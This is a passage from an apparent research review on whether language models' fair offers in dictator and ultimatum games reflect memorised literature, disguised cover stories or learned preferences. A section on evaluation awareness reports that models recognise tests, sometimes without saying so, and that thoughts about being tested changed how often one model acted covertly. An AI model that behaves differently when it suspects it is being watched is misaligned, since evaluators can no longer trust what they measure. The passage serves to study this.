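In the first experiment, a fourth group played without a picture and offered 60.2 chips, close to the offer in the splitting version. The offers in the first two rows are less generous than they look, because each chip was worth 8 eurocents to the proposer and 4 to the responder. Equal earnings required an offer of about 67 chips. The average offer in the giving version left the proposer with 4.08 euros and the responder with 1.96, compared with 2.87 and 2.56 euros in the taking version.

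Proposers might offer more in the taking version because they expect an owner to reject a low offer. The second and third experiments tested this. In the second, some proposers learned that the responder did not know the chips were worth twice as much to the proposer. If fear of rejection explained the higher offers, these proposers could have exploited that ignorance, and the gap between the taking and giving versions should have shrunk. The gap was about 10 chips when responders were ignorant and 11 when they were informed.

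In the third experiment, a rejection destroyed 90% of the proposer's own share for some proposers and only 10% for others. Those with a lot to lose offered 45 chips on average, while those with little to lose offered 36. Yet even those with little to lose offered 12 chips more in the taking version than in the giving version. The gap was 17 chips for those with a lot to lose, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

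Leliveld concludes that people are reluctant to harm someone else's claim for their own benefit. Participants rated themselves as more entitled to the chips in the giving version, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in offers. A low offer may therefore come from a sincere belief that the chips are one's own rather than from selfishness. But the ratings are weaker evidence than the offers, because participants gave them after deciding and may have been justifying their offers.

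Two other features of the design call for caution. The instructions promised payment based on chips, but everyone received 6 euros whatever they had offered. Participants were also asked how many chips to take in the taking version, but how many the responder should get in the other two. People who tend to name moderate numbers would leave more to the responder in the taking version for that reason alone. In the third experiment, offers were nearly the same in the two versions with the same question.

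### Dictators have no reply to predict

The recipient can't reject a dictator's gift, so F(X) in the formula for a proposer's choice equals 1 whatever the dictator gives. If a story affects choices only by changing guesses about the other player's reply, it should not change how much a dictator gives.

For simple labels, that prediction holds up well. In three large dictator experiments published in 2013, Dreber, Ellingsen, Johannesson and Rand varied the name of the game and, in one experiment, the label on the dictator's action. They found no detectable change in giving. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* cites this as evidence that superficial labels do not change people's preferences. *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game* draws the same contrast between the two games in its title. According to Capraro and colleagues, experiments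 that compare giving with taking in dictator games have had mixed results, with neither version clearly making people more generous. These results fit poorly with Leliveld's findings, since a proposer who loses only 10% after a rejection is almost a dictator.

Morally loaded words, however, can change people's choices. Capraro and colleagues summarize a 2019 experiment by Capraro and Vanzo in which dictators could either keep all the money or hand all of it over. Six groups saw these options worded differently. One group chose whether to "steal" the money, another whether to "boost" the other person with it, and the others whether to "take", "demand", "give" or "donate" it. Dictators in the "steal" group were the most likely to hand over the money, and those in the "boost" group were the least likely. There was no significant difference between the two neutral verbs, "give" and "take". People's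 judgments of how morally right or wrong each action was could explain the effect.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot account for this result. With the total set to 1, a dictator who keeps everything has a utility of 1 − β, and one who hands everything over has a utility of −α. Since β is below 1 and α is not negative, keeping everything is always better. The gap between the players is the same size either way, so a dislike of inequality gives the dictator no reason to hand it all over. A preference about payoffs alone therefore doesn't explain why people respond to the word "steal".

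People anticipate this effect. Capraro and colleagues let 332 recipients choose which of the six wordings a dictator would see, with 50 cents at stake. The recipients picked "steal" more often than the one in six expected by chance. In a follow-up study, recipients who chose "steal" were more likely than those who chose "boost" to believe they would get the money.

Dictators also respond to less obvious hints about who has a claim to the money. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* compared three sets of dictator game instructions in a classroom. Students who saw the task as dividing something up gave 52% on average, and those who saw it as a test of generosity gave 35%. All three sets were standard research instructions, so a difference of 17 percentage points can arise even when nobody means to change the story.

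Hoffman and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they combined a story with an earned role. In a plain dictator game that other researchers had run earlier, about 20% of dictators gave 4 dollars or more out of 10. When the dictators were sellers who had won the quiz, only 4% gave 4 dollars and none gave 5. The buyer had to accept any price, so fear of rejection cannot explain the low gifts. The failed replications by Demiral and Möllerström concern the ultimatum game, so they do not count against this result.

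A dictator may still care what the experimenter thinks. To remove that concern, Hoffman and colleagues had 36 dictators decide in complete privacy. Each opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box and found ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. They put any ten of these back in the envelope and kept the rest. Two other envelopes in each session contained only paper, so a recipient who found no money could not tell whether the sender had kept it. About two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and only two gave half.

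Hoffman and colleagues take this as evidence that much apparent fairness is concern about what other people think. Beliefs about an audience can therefore still affect choices in the dictator game, even though the recipient cannot reply. A phrase such as "steal the money" may change what dictators give partly by reminding them how their choice would look.

Both readings have support, but for different kinds of change. Renaming a game mostly affects games in which players have to guess what others will do. Changing who has a claim to the money, or how an act is described morally, can affect dictators too, and a change of norm explains those effects more naturally. Most cover stories for language models change several of these things at once. A model that splits 100 points equally but keeps most of a seller's profit may therefore be responding to the story much as people do, so the change alone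 does not show that the model memorized the equal split.

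## How can one tell whether a model recognizes the game?

A new cover story weakens the memorized-result explanation only if the model does not recognize the game behind it. This is hard to check, partly because "recognition" can mean three things. A model may identify the specific game, for example by connecting the telescope story with the ultimatum game. It may realize only that it is in some experiment or test. Or it may use either kind of knowledge, and make a different offer than it otherwise would. The memorized-result explanation requires the model to use what it knows, but most available methods measure only whether it has the knowledge.

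### Asking the model

The most direct method is a recognition probe, in which researchers show the model the description in a separate session and ask what it resembles. The session has to be separate because asking before the model plays would reveal the disguise, and asking afterward may lead the model to tailor its answer to the choice it made.

The best-known use of this method concerns a coordination game. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and two colleagues reported that groups of language models develop shared conventions in the naming game. The program pairs agents at random, and each picks a symbol, such as F or J. Both agents gain 100 points if the symbols match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own past rounds. After enough rounds, the whole group used the same symbol, although no agent had instructions to bring that about.

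Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might just be repeating what researchers have written about such games. They gave the rules to 14 models, ranging from small open ones, such as a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They asked each model ten times, "Does this setup remind you of any existing model or theory in social science?" They also asked it to name the theory, explain the analogy, give the best move after a successful match, and predict how the game would "converge globally". GPT-4.1 then marked whether each of the 140 answers identified a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice, and predicted that everyone would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg checked these marks by hand.

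Most models identified the type of game and the best move. They did less well at predicting convergence, though many did. In the example answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 described a repeated coordination game and mentioned the Battle of the Sexes, the textbook name for the dilemma about the concert and the soccer game. It did not mention the naming game.

A model needs its training text to name the game, but it can work out the best move from the payoffs without having read about conventions. Suppose there are two symbols and the partner repeats its last choice with probability p. Repeating that choice earns 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points on average, and switching earns 100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p, so repeating is better whenever p is above one half. Even a correct name may show only that the model can classify a set of rules, as an economics student can classify an unfamiliar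 exam question.

A model asked which theory a description resembles will also tend to name one. Barrie and Törnberg did not ask this question about ordinary situations, such as two colleagues choosing a file format, so there is no baseline. Suppose a model says "dictator game" for nine in ten disguised versions, but also for eight in ten real letters to an advice column about sharing money. Its answers would then be weak evidence that the disguise had failed.

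A model that doesn't name the game may still answer from memory. Phrases such as "another participant" and "100 points" are common in published instructions, and they could prompt the usual answer even if the model never names the game.

Barrie and Törnberg also argue that swapping symbols, for example by using unusual Unicode characters as the options, is unlikely to hide a game's general structure. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the rules and payoffs remain visible. The argument may not apply to a new cover story, which changes much more of the text. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but concede that this requires a new model of human behavior worth studying and evidence that language models behave similarly. They regard the problem as intractable without strict control over the training data.

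### Does recognizing a game mean recalling the answer?

The original experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), disagree in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that a model can recognize a game and still take the prompt literally, without adding anything from its training. The recognition probe does not rule this out, though they admit that the point is difficult to test conclusively.

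They also give reasons specific to the naming game. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. Since most research on the naming game involves large populations, they infer that the models were not relying on that research. They point out that the strategy GPT-4.1 recommended, sticking with the first successful symbol, would have kept the group from agreeing, since some pairs would have stuck with F and others with J. Finally, a small group of agents committed to a different symbol could overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the models were following a script with a fixed ending.

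The models' answers about a single opponent are weak evidence. The prompt describes a game with "Player 2", so the models read it correctly, and they could still have learned from the literature how to play. The argument about sticking with a symbol is better, but it excludes only the most rigid strategy. An agent that repeats what works and switches after several failures is also following familiar advice, and a group of such agents can reach agreement. The overturned conventions do rule out a memorized winner.

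Bin Tareaf found another reason for caution in SILICA, a set of test environments that includes a naming game with ten names. Several models agreed from the first rounds, always on the first name in the list, and he initially thought they were recalling a known result. When he gave each agent the names in a different order, most groups still agreed but needed more rounds, so much of the speed had come from the order of the list.

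In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues concede a good deal about fairness games. They chose a coordination game because its options are interchangeable, so a model can't learn from a textbook whether F or J will win. The ultimatum game lacks this protection because the literature reports what people typically offer. In a footnote, the researchers mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models said they had based their ultimatum choices on existing literature.

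Even those statements don't prove that the models used the literature. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's reports about its internal states may come from pattern matching on surface cues. A model asked why it offered half may cite experiments because written explanations of ultimatum offers usually do.

The reply is therefore right that recognition alone does not show recall, but Barrie and Törnberg's doubt remains strongest for games with a famous answer. Settling the matter requires evidence about the models' choices. For example, Bin Tareaf asked models outside the game session whether they recognized each game and found that their answers predicted none of his behavioral measures.

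### How often do newer models detect an experiment?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) contains the largest set of recognition probes so far. It checks 576 simulations of social behavior from 350 papers against six requirements, one of which is that the models should not be able to tell what the experiment is about. Six models from 2026 read the original instructions: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3. Another prompt then told the models to forget those instructions, decide whether they replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Three models judged the answers.

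| Type of simulation | Number in the review | Average share of answers that identified the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, dictator and similar bargaining games | 16 | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 28 | 91.2% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 29 | 77.1% |
| Coordination games | 8 | 63.3% |
| Negotiation | 26 | 54.3% |
| All types | 576 | 65.2% |

The shares leave out simulations with missing prompts. For the bargaining games, the percentages imply 14 usable simulations and 84 answers, all but four of which identified the experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 identified the experiment in all 14 simulations.

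The negotiation simulations are closer to disguised versions because they place the bargaining in a realistic setting, such as a job offer or a sale. The models identified them much less often, which suggests that a cover story may make a game harder to recognize. But these simulations also often have different rules and fewer famous precedents, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the story.

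In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 identified the experiment in 50.8% of cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to growing capability and concludes that "more capable models are less suitable for replicating these experiments". This is plausible, but the pilot used different papers as well as different models. The newer models may also have seen some of the reviewed papers, including their prompts, during training. Testing old and new models on the same unpublished prompts would be a cleaner comparison.

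These figures probably overstate what models notice while playing, because the question mentioned that someone was studying a phenomenon. A model may be able to identify an experiment when asked but never consider the possibility otherwise.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also tries to show that models use what they recognize. One of the experiments it reran concerns the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend toward balance, so that the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend. When the prompt stated all the relationships, 60.7% of 640 runs with Llama 3 70B ended in balance, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The share fell to 34.4% in a redesigned version where the agents had personalities and had to infer the relationships from conversation.

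The redesign made the theory harder to recognize, but it also removed information that an agent needs to act on it. An agent that does not know who dislikes whom will struggle to balance the relationships, whether or not it has heard of Heider. In isomorphic games, players know the same things when they choose, so the redesign produced a different game.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for phrases such as "ultimatum game" or "classic experiment". Such a mention is better evidence of recognition than an answer to a leading question, because no one has suggested to the model that there is something to recognize. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the model did not recognize the game. The Federal Reserve study discussed in the next section also uses this kind of written reasoning.

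The best evidence on this comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models write with what happens inside them. They started from 16 pairs of prompts that gave the same task but presented it either as a real user's request or as an evaluation. For each pair they recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers a(x) for each prompt x, and averaged the differences:

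v = (1/16) · Σ [a(ordinary prompt) − a(test prompt)]

The more the model's activity on a new prompt points in the direction v, the more the prompt resembles ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues tested this measure on prompts from an honesty benchmark and on real conversations with a chatbot. In a random pair with one of each, the real conversation would score higher more than 70% of the time in every model, at the layer of the network where the measure worked best. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

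The models almost never wrote that they were being tested. GPT-5.4, as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers. The internal measure barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign; the correlation was always below 0.19. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mention being tested.

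Format can distort the internal measure too, because benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that detectors of this kind respond mainly to the standard benchmark format and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues matched the style and content of their 16 pairs, but the benchmark and the conversations they then compared differ in topic, style and length. Their models probably detect more than their written output shows, but it is unclear how much of this is recognition of a test.

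Leading commercial models also recognize tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects several results published by Anthropic. While working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested on that benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Anthropic also found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Anthropic's Mythos model behaving as if it knew about a test, though its reasoning showed no sign of this.

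None of these tests is a fairness game, and apart from the BrowseComp case they show only that models recognize some test. Recognizing a test could still change how a model plays a disguised game. In the experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, most dictators gave nothing when their choices were private. If training has rewarded a model for answers that graders like, a prompt that looks like a test might make it more generous even if it doesn't recognize the dictator game. A realistic setting may not prevent this, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not how realistic the scenario is. For example, few people would ask a chatbot to divide telescope hours under such rules, however convincing the description of the observatory is.

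Researchers can edit a model's reasoning to test whether it uses its knowledge of the game. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In an ultimatum game, one could delete the sentence "this is the ultimatum game", let the model continue, and see whether the offer changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently, so the effect may differ between models.

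### Naming the game on purpose

A simpler way to test whether a model uses its knowledge of a game is to name the game in the prompt used to play it, as Bin Tareaf does in one condition. If the name changes the model's choices, knowledge associated with the name can influence them.

Adding the game's name to a disguised version is more informative than adding it to the plain version. If the name makes no difference in the plain version, the model may already have recognized the game, or recognizing it may not affect the model's choices. Suppose a model gives 50 of 100 points in a plain dictator game and 30 in a disguised one. If it gives 48 when the disguised version includes the words "dictator game", the disguise probably lowered the gift by hiding the game. If it still gives 30, the disguise probably changed something else, such as who seems to have a claim to the goods.

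Naming the game also reveals that the situation is an experiment, and the word "dictator" has its own connotations. People sometimes cooperate more when the same game is called the Community Game than when it is called the Wall Street Game, although neither name refers to a known result. A control condition with an invented name, such as "the Marlow game", would show how much of the change comes from revealing that there is an experiment. The name could also push the model toward either textbook answer, giving half or giving nothing. Researchers should therefore look at the whole distribution of gifts, since shifts in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged.

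### Certifying that a game is new

Researchers can check whether a model could have read about a game, rather than test whether it recognizes the game. Teo (2026) proposes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that researchers certify a game as new before they test any model on it. They would search large public sources of training text for the game's payoff structure and naming conventions, including the web archive Common Crawl, arXiv, Stack Exchange and game theory course materials on GitHub. A game would count as new only if it were absent from all of them. Searching in advance would prevent researchers from later blaming an awkward result on hidden training data. Teo has not carried out the proposal.

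Teo calls for new games to test a theory about how models differ from people. The theory represents a human choice as y + δ, where y is the choice that standard game theory prescribes and δ is a systematic departure caused by people's limited capacity to compute. According to the theory, a model retrieves y from its training text in well-known games, so its δ is close to zero. In a new game, the model has to compute its choice, and a δ with a different pattern should appear.

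The theory fits the dictator game badly. In that game y is zero, so δ is the gift, and GPT-4o's gifts are larger than the human average, not close to zero. Teo's own review of earlier studies also finds that models make more equal offers than people do. These results would make more sense if models retrieved the fair behavior reported in experiments rather than the equilibrium. The case for certifying games in advance does not depend on the theory, though.

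A disguised version of a fairness game is never entirely new, because it keeps the payoff structure of a textbook game. A search could show only that the story is new, which rules out recall of that particular text but not recognition of the underlying game. A game with a new payoff structure could be entirely new, but there would be no human results to compare with the model's until someone ran the experiment with people.

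Searches also miss a lot, because companies train models on private and machine-written text that outsiders can't inspect, and a keyword search may overlook a translation or a paraphrase. Barrie and Törnberg mention an alternative that doesn't require access to the training data, which is to measure how predictable each word of the prompt is to a model. Unusually predictable text may have been in the training data. For a disguised version, this again tests whether the wording is familiar, not the structure. Even if a game is shown to be new to one model, it may not be new to later ones, because a published game can enter their training text.

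*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training text ends around 1930. That text can't include anything about the ultimatum game, which came half a century later. If the model still offered half, it could not be recalling experiments on the game. But its training text would include plenty of older writing about fair shares, so a learned norm could still explain the offer.

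## Do equal splits survive a new cover story?

Only some equal splits survive. When researchers retold the dictator game as a currency trade, one model went from offering about half of the money to offering almost nothing. Another kept offering half in a story about leftover yen. A third offered nothing in the plain version but about an eighth in a story about rent.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) report these results in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve. They tested ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small, so current leading systems may behave differently.

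### One plain game, three questions

In the plain version, Player A offers Player B a share p of a pot. If Player B accepts, they divide the pot as proposed. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps all of it. The standard dictator game doesn't let Player B refuse, but adding that option here shouldn't matter. As in the impunity game, refusing costs Player B the offer and costs Player A nothing, so it only widens the gap between them.

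Cook and colleagues asked for p in three ways. The model advised Player A, played as Player A, or divided a pot with the user, who took Player B's place.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
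| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

These are average offers, calculated from the paper's regressions for prompts that did not ask for a rationale. They are approximate because they ignore the size of the pot, whose coefficient per dollar rounds to zero. Averages can also hide two clusters, as with the Llama 4 models, which tended to alternate between offers near zero and offers near half.

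Llama 4 Scout offered about 1% as an adviser and 45% as a player. A model whose preferences depended only on outcomes would offer the same in both roles. But the adviser prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants "the highest possible number of points", while the player prompts don't include a goal, so Scout may have been following that instruction.

OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 are more puzzling because they recommended giving away about half despite that reminder, which was bad advice for the player they were supposed to help.

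A tendency to please the user could explain some generosity when the user is the recipient. It can't be the whole explanation, since both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered an anonymous Player B.

As a check, Cook and colleagues also ran a game in which Player A divides the pot into two parts and Player B chooses one. Even a selfish Player A should split equally here, and every model's average offer was between about 46% and 60%. Gemma 3 offered about half in this game and nothing in the dictator game, so it was responding to the rules. OLMo 2 offered half in both, as would a model that always chose the middle of the scale from 0 to 1.

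### Are these models more averse to inequality than people?

Based on a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula, Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people typically are. Their estimates of the weight on being ahead (usually written β, but α in their paper, which swaps the two symbols) run from about 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2, except for Llama 4 Maverick's, which is 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.

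For their human benchmark, Cook and colleagues cite Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. Its average human weights are 0.425 on being behind and 0.291 on being ahead. Cook and colleagues give the benchmark in logarithms, as −0.86 and −0.71. The first figure matches the human weight on being behind, but because the letters are swapped, the paper compares it with the models' weight on being ahead. The second doesn't match, since the logarithm of 0.291 is −1.23. An expanded version of the meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), puts the weight on being ahead at 0.331, whose logarithm doesn't match either.

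Correcting these errors makes the models look even less like people. Phi 4's weight rises to 1.5, against a human average of about 0.3. But Fehr and Schmidt rule out weights above 1 as implausible, and none of the 85 human estimates is that high. An equal split requires only a weight above one half, so something other than equal splits must explain the larger estimates.

They come from the way the estimates treat randomness. Cook and colleagues assume that a model chooses each offer p with a probability proportional to e^(U(p)/λ), where U is the Fehr–Schmidt utility and λ measures how random the choices are. Below an equal split, each extra unit offered changes U by 2β − 1. Above it, each extra unit lowers U by 1 + 2α. The probabilities therefore depend on only two quantities:

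(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

The predicted offers depend on only two ratios, which aren't enough to determine the three parameters β, α and λ. The published estimates for Phi 4 are roughly β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. Setting β = 0.81, α = 0.24 and λ = 0.10 gives the same two ratios, apart from rounding, so it predicts the same offers and fits the data equally well.

If a model's offers cluster at half, the data show that β is above one half, higher than the human average, but not how much higher. They show almost nothing about α. Ross, Kim and Lo fitted the same formula to earlier models' ultimatum choices in *LLM economicus?* (2024) and found that the models were more averse than people to being ahead and less averse to being behind.

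### Selling currency at half price

In the main disguised version, a trader holds currency worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market rate for the full $100,000. At a 10% discount, the buyer pays $90,000 and gains $10,000, which corresponds to an offer of 10% in the plain version.

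| Share or discount p | Plain version, if accepted (Player A, Player B) | Currency trade, if accepted (trader, buyer's gain) | Either version, if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000, $0 | $100,000, $0 | $100,000, $0 |
| 10% | $90,000, $10,000 | $90,000, $10,000 | $100,000, $0 |
| 50% | $50,000, $50,000 | $50,000, $50,000 | $100,000, $0 |
| 100% | $0, $100,000 | $0, $100,000 | $100,000, $0 |

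The payoffs match in every row if the buyer can resell the currency at the market rate. The plain version gives Player B's payoff, but in the currency version the model has to work out the buyer's gain. The wording is also a little confused, since the trader can first offer "a portion" of the currency but then sells all of it. One printed version also mentions market volatility, which might justify a small discount for a guaranteed sale.

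A bigger problem is that the story contains its own reasons to offer nothing. The trader already owns the currency, whereas the pot in the plain version belongs to nobody yet. Traders are supposed to make money, and a financial institution is a distant recipient with no obvious need. Asking what the trader "should" choose also invites professional advice. An equal split would mean selling $100,000 of currency for $50,000 when the full price is available. A model that has learned how markets work would advise against that even if its training data had never included a dictator game. People also give less when a story casts them as sellers.

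Cook and colleagues wrote two other kinds of disguise. In one, the user has returned from Japan with yen and can exchange it at full value or sell it at a discount to a friend who is moving there. The payoffs again match those of the plain version, but the user now pays for any generosity. In the plain wording where the model divides a pot with the user, the user benefits from the model's generosity. A model that always favored the user would therefore look generous in that wording and selfish in the yen story.

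In the other story, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent by a share p for a year. A tenant who refuses can leave after finding a replacement tenant, and the landlord still receives the full rent. This story does not have the same structure as the plain version, because a tenant who leaves has to find another home, while a Player B who refuses gets nothing. In one of the story's two versions, the tenant asks how large a reduction the landlord will offer, so the answer is a prediction about someone else rather than a choice about sharing.

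### How far did the offers fall?

All of these disguises ask the model for advice or a prediction, so the fairest plain baseline is the adviser wording.

| Model | Plain version, as adviser | Rent stories (two versions) | Yen sold to an acquaintance | Currency trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 22%, 6% | 39% | 0–6% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 16%, 6% | 53% | 12–29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 23%, 23% | 16% | 11–24% |
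| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 26%, 28% | 13% | 14–43% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 13%, 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | – | 0% | 0% |

The last column contains ranges because the regression for the trader story uses the logarithm of the position's value, and the base isn't stated. The ranges cover natural and base-10 logarithms for a position of $201,000, the amount in the printed prompt. Each estimate is based on about 40 answers per model. Cook and colleagues' tables don't include disguised results for the three Mistral models.

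OLMo 2's offers fell most clearly, from about half to almost nothing. Phi 4 also offered much less as a currency trader, but its offers did not fall when the user was selling yen to an acquaintance. In a separate first-person version of the yen story, Phi 4 offered 37% and OLMo 2 only 15%. For Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, the trader estimate is too uncertain to show whether offers fell.

How far the Llama 4 models' offers fell depends on the baseline. Their offers were zero in the trader and yen stories. Scout had offered 45% as a player, but only about 1% as an adviser in the plain version. The switch from player to adviser, together with the reminder about points, is therefore enough to account for nearly all of the fall from 45%.

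Gemma 3 moved in the opposite direction in the rent stories. It offered nothing in the plain version, but it also began to share when Cook and colleagues gave the models fictional identities, such as a secretary or an accountant. The identity accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, compared with less than 6% for each of the other models they tested this way.

### Did the new story hide the literature?

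After reading the models' written reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works at least partly by making models less likely to draw on research about dictator and ultimatum games. They don't claim to have separated the effect of knowing this research from the effect of the models' preferences, and they don't report testing whether the models recognized the disguised games.

The plain version prompted some models to use that research, but they applied it to the wrong game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%, a finding about the ultimatum game, where a rejected proposer gets nothing. Here a refusal would have left Player A with the whole pot, so Player A had no reason to worry about acceptance. Gemma 3 made the same mistake with the other textbook answer to the ultimatum game, defending a selfish offer on the grounds that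 the other player would accept "something rather than nothing".

Some of the apparent fairness may therefore come from models misreading the rules. A model that believes a refusal would be costly has a selfish reason to offer half, and its caution would appear in the Fehr–Schmidt estimates as aversion to being ahead. The trader story also includes a refusal, but the model can more easily see that it costs nothing, because the trader then sells at the market rate. If the disguise hid the ultimatum game, it may have lowered offers by helping the models understand the rules.

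OLMo 2's results best support Cook and colleagues' reading. In the plain adviser version, the model recommended giving away half despite an instruction to maximize points. In the trader story, which has no such instruction, it recommended giving almost nothing. A remembered result about fair offers could explain why the model went against the instruction in the plain version.

Phi 4's answers in the yen story are harder to explain by memorization. If it offered half in the plain version only because it had memorized the literature, and the yen story hid the connection to that literature, its offers should have fallen. Perhaps it recognized the game anyway, or perhaps it often answers 0.5 when asked for a number between 0 and 1.

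Cook and colleagues also suggest that models' offers, like people's, fall as the story makes the players more distant or anonymous. The yen story allows a direct test of distance, because the buyer is a best friend in one version and an acquaintance in the other. Offers in the two versions differed by at most about two percentage points for any model, and the direction varied. This kind of closeness had no measurable effect, but even the best friend was buying currency, so the commercial setting may still have mattered.

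The job-search experiment by Cook and colleagues is another reason for caution. Many models recognized the problem as a standard one from economics, so the researchers retold it as a problem of selling an asset. The new story made most of the models they could compare look less patient, but made OLMo 2 and Phi 4 look more patient. The researchers say lost knowledge is one possible reason and that there may be others.

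A cleaner design would vary an experiment's name and its content separately. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this for a well-known framing effect, in which people choose a safe option more often when the instructions describe the outcomes as gains rather than losses. When the prompt did not name the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the safe option under both descriptions. When the prompt named it, the model chose the safe option 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses, a gap of 62 percentage points. On newly invented scenarios, naming the experiment produced a larger gap of 79 points.

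Memory of one textbook scenario can't explain that result, since the gap was larger where the scenario was new. The model may instead have learned how people generally behave in such experiments and copied that behavior when the prompt named the game. The Federal Reserve study has no comparable condition, such as a currency trade that the prompt identifies as a dictator game.

### Steering a model between fairness and self-interest

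Cook and colleagues also changed the models' choices without changing the story, by means of control vectors. A control vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. They built theirs from pairs of trader prompts that differed by only a few words. One prompt in each pair described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent", and the other described it as "a fair and equitable agent". If v(x) is the model's activity for the first prompt and v(y) its activity for the second, the direction is

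Δ = v(x) − v(y)

The researchers add sΔ to the model's activity while it answers a new prompt. A positive s pushes the model toward self-interest, and a negative s pushes it toward fairness.

They tried this on Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about 100 answers at each strength. In the trader story the offers changed only slightly, probably because they were already close to zero. The effect was much larger in the plain game with the user, even though the direction came from the trader story. Positive strengths moved offers toward zero and negative ones toward half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 began to split equally.

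This suggests that the model processes the two versions in partly the same way. If it had only memorized an equal split as the answer to the words "dictator game", there would be no obvious reason for a direction built from currency trades to change that answer. The result fits a learned norm or an outcome preference better than simple recall.

The steering experiment doesn't rule out recall. Textbooks describe the two standard answers to these games as "rational" and "fair", so the control vector may push the model from one remembered answer to the other. The experiment also shows only that the direction can change offers, not that a new story changes them in this way. To test that, researchers could measure the distance between the plain and trader prompts along Δ without steering, and check whether it predicts each model's drop in offers.

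A game with different payoffs would show what the steering pushes toward. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable game, along with prompts that tell the model to be generous or egoistic. The dictator has $100, and the other player receives only 25 cents for each dollar the dictator gives up. To make the payoffs equal, the dictator must give up $80, which leaves both players with $20. The answer should move toward $80 if the steering favors equal outcomes, or toward $50 if it favors the familiar equal split.

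### Small rewordings and forty new stories

Einwiller and colleagues measured how much a model's choices in the dictator game shift even without a new story. Besides their ten neutral wordings, they tried eight units for the goods, eight amounts, and eight system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the user's message).

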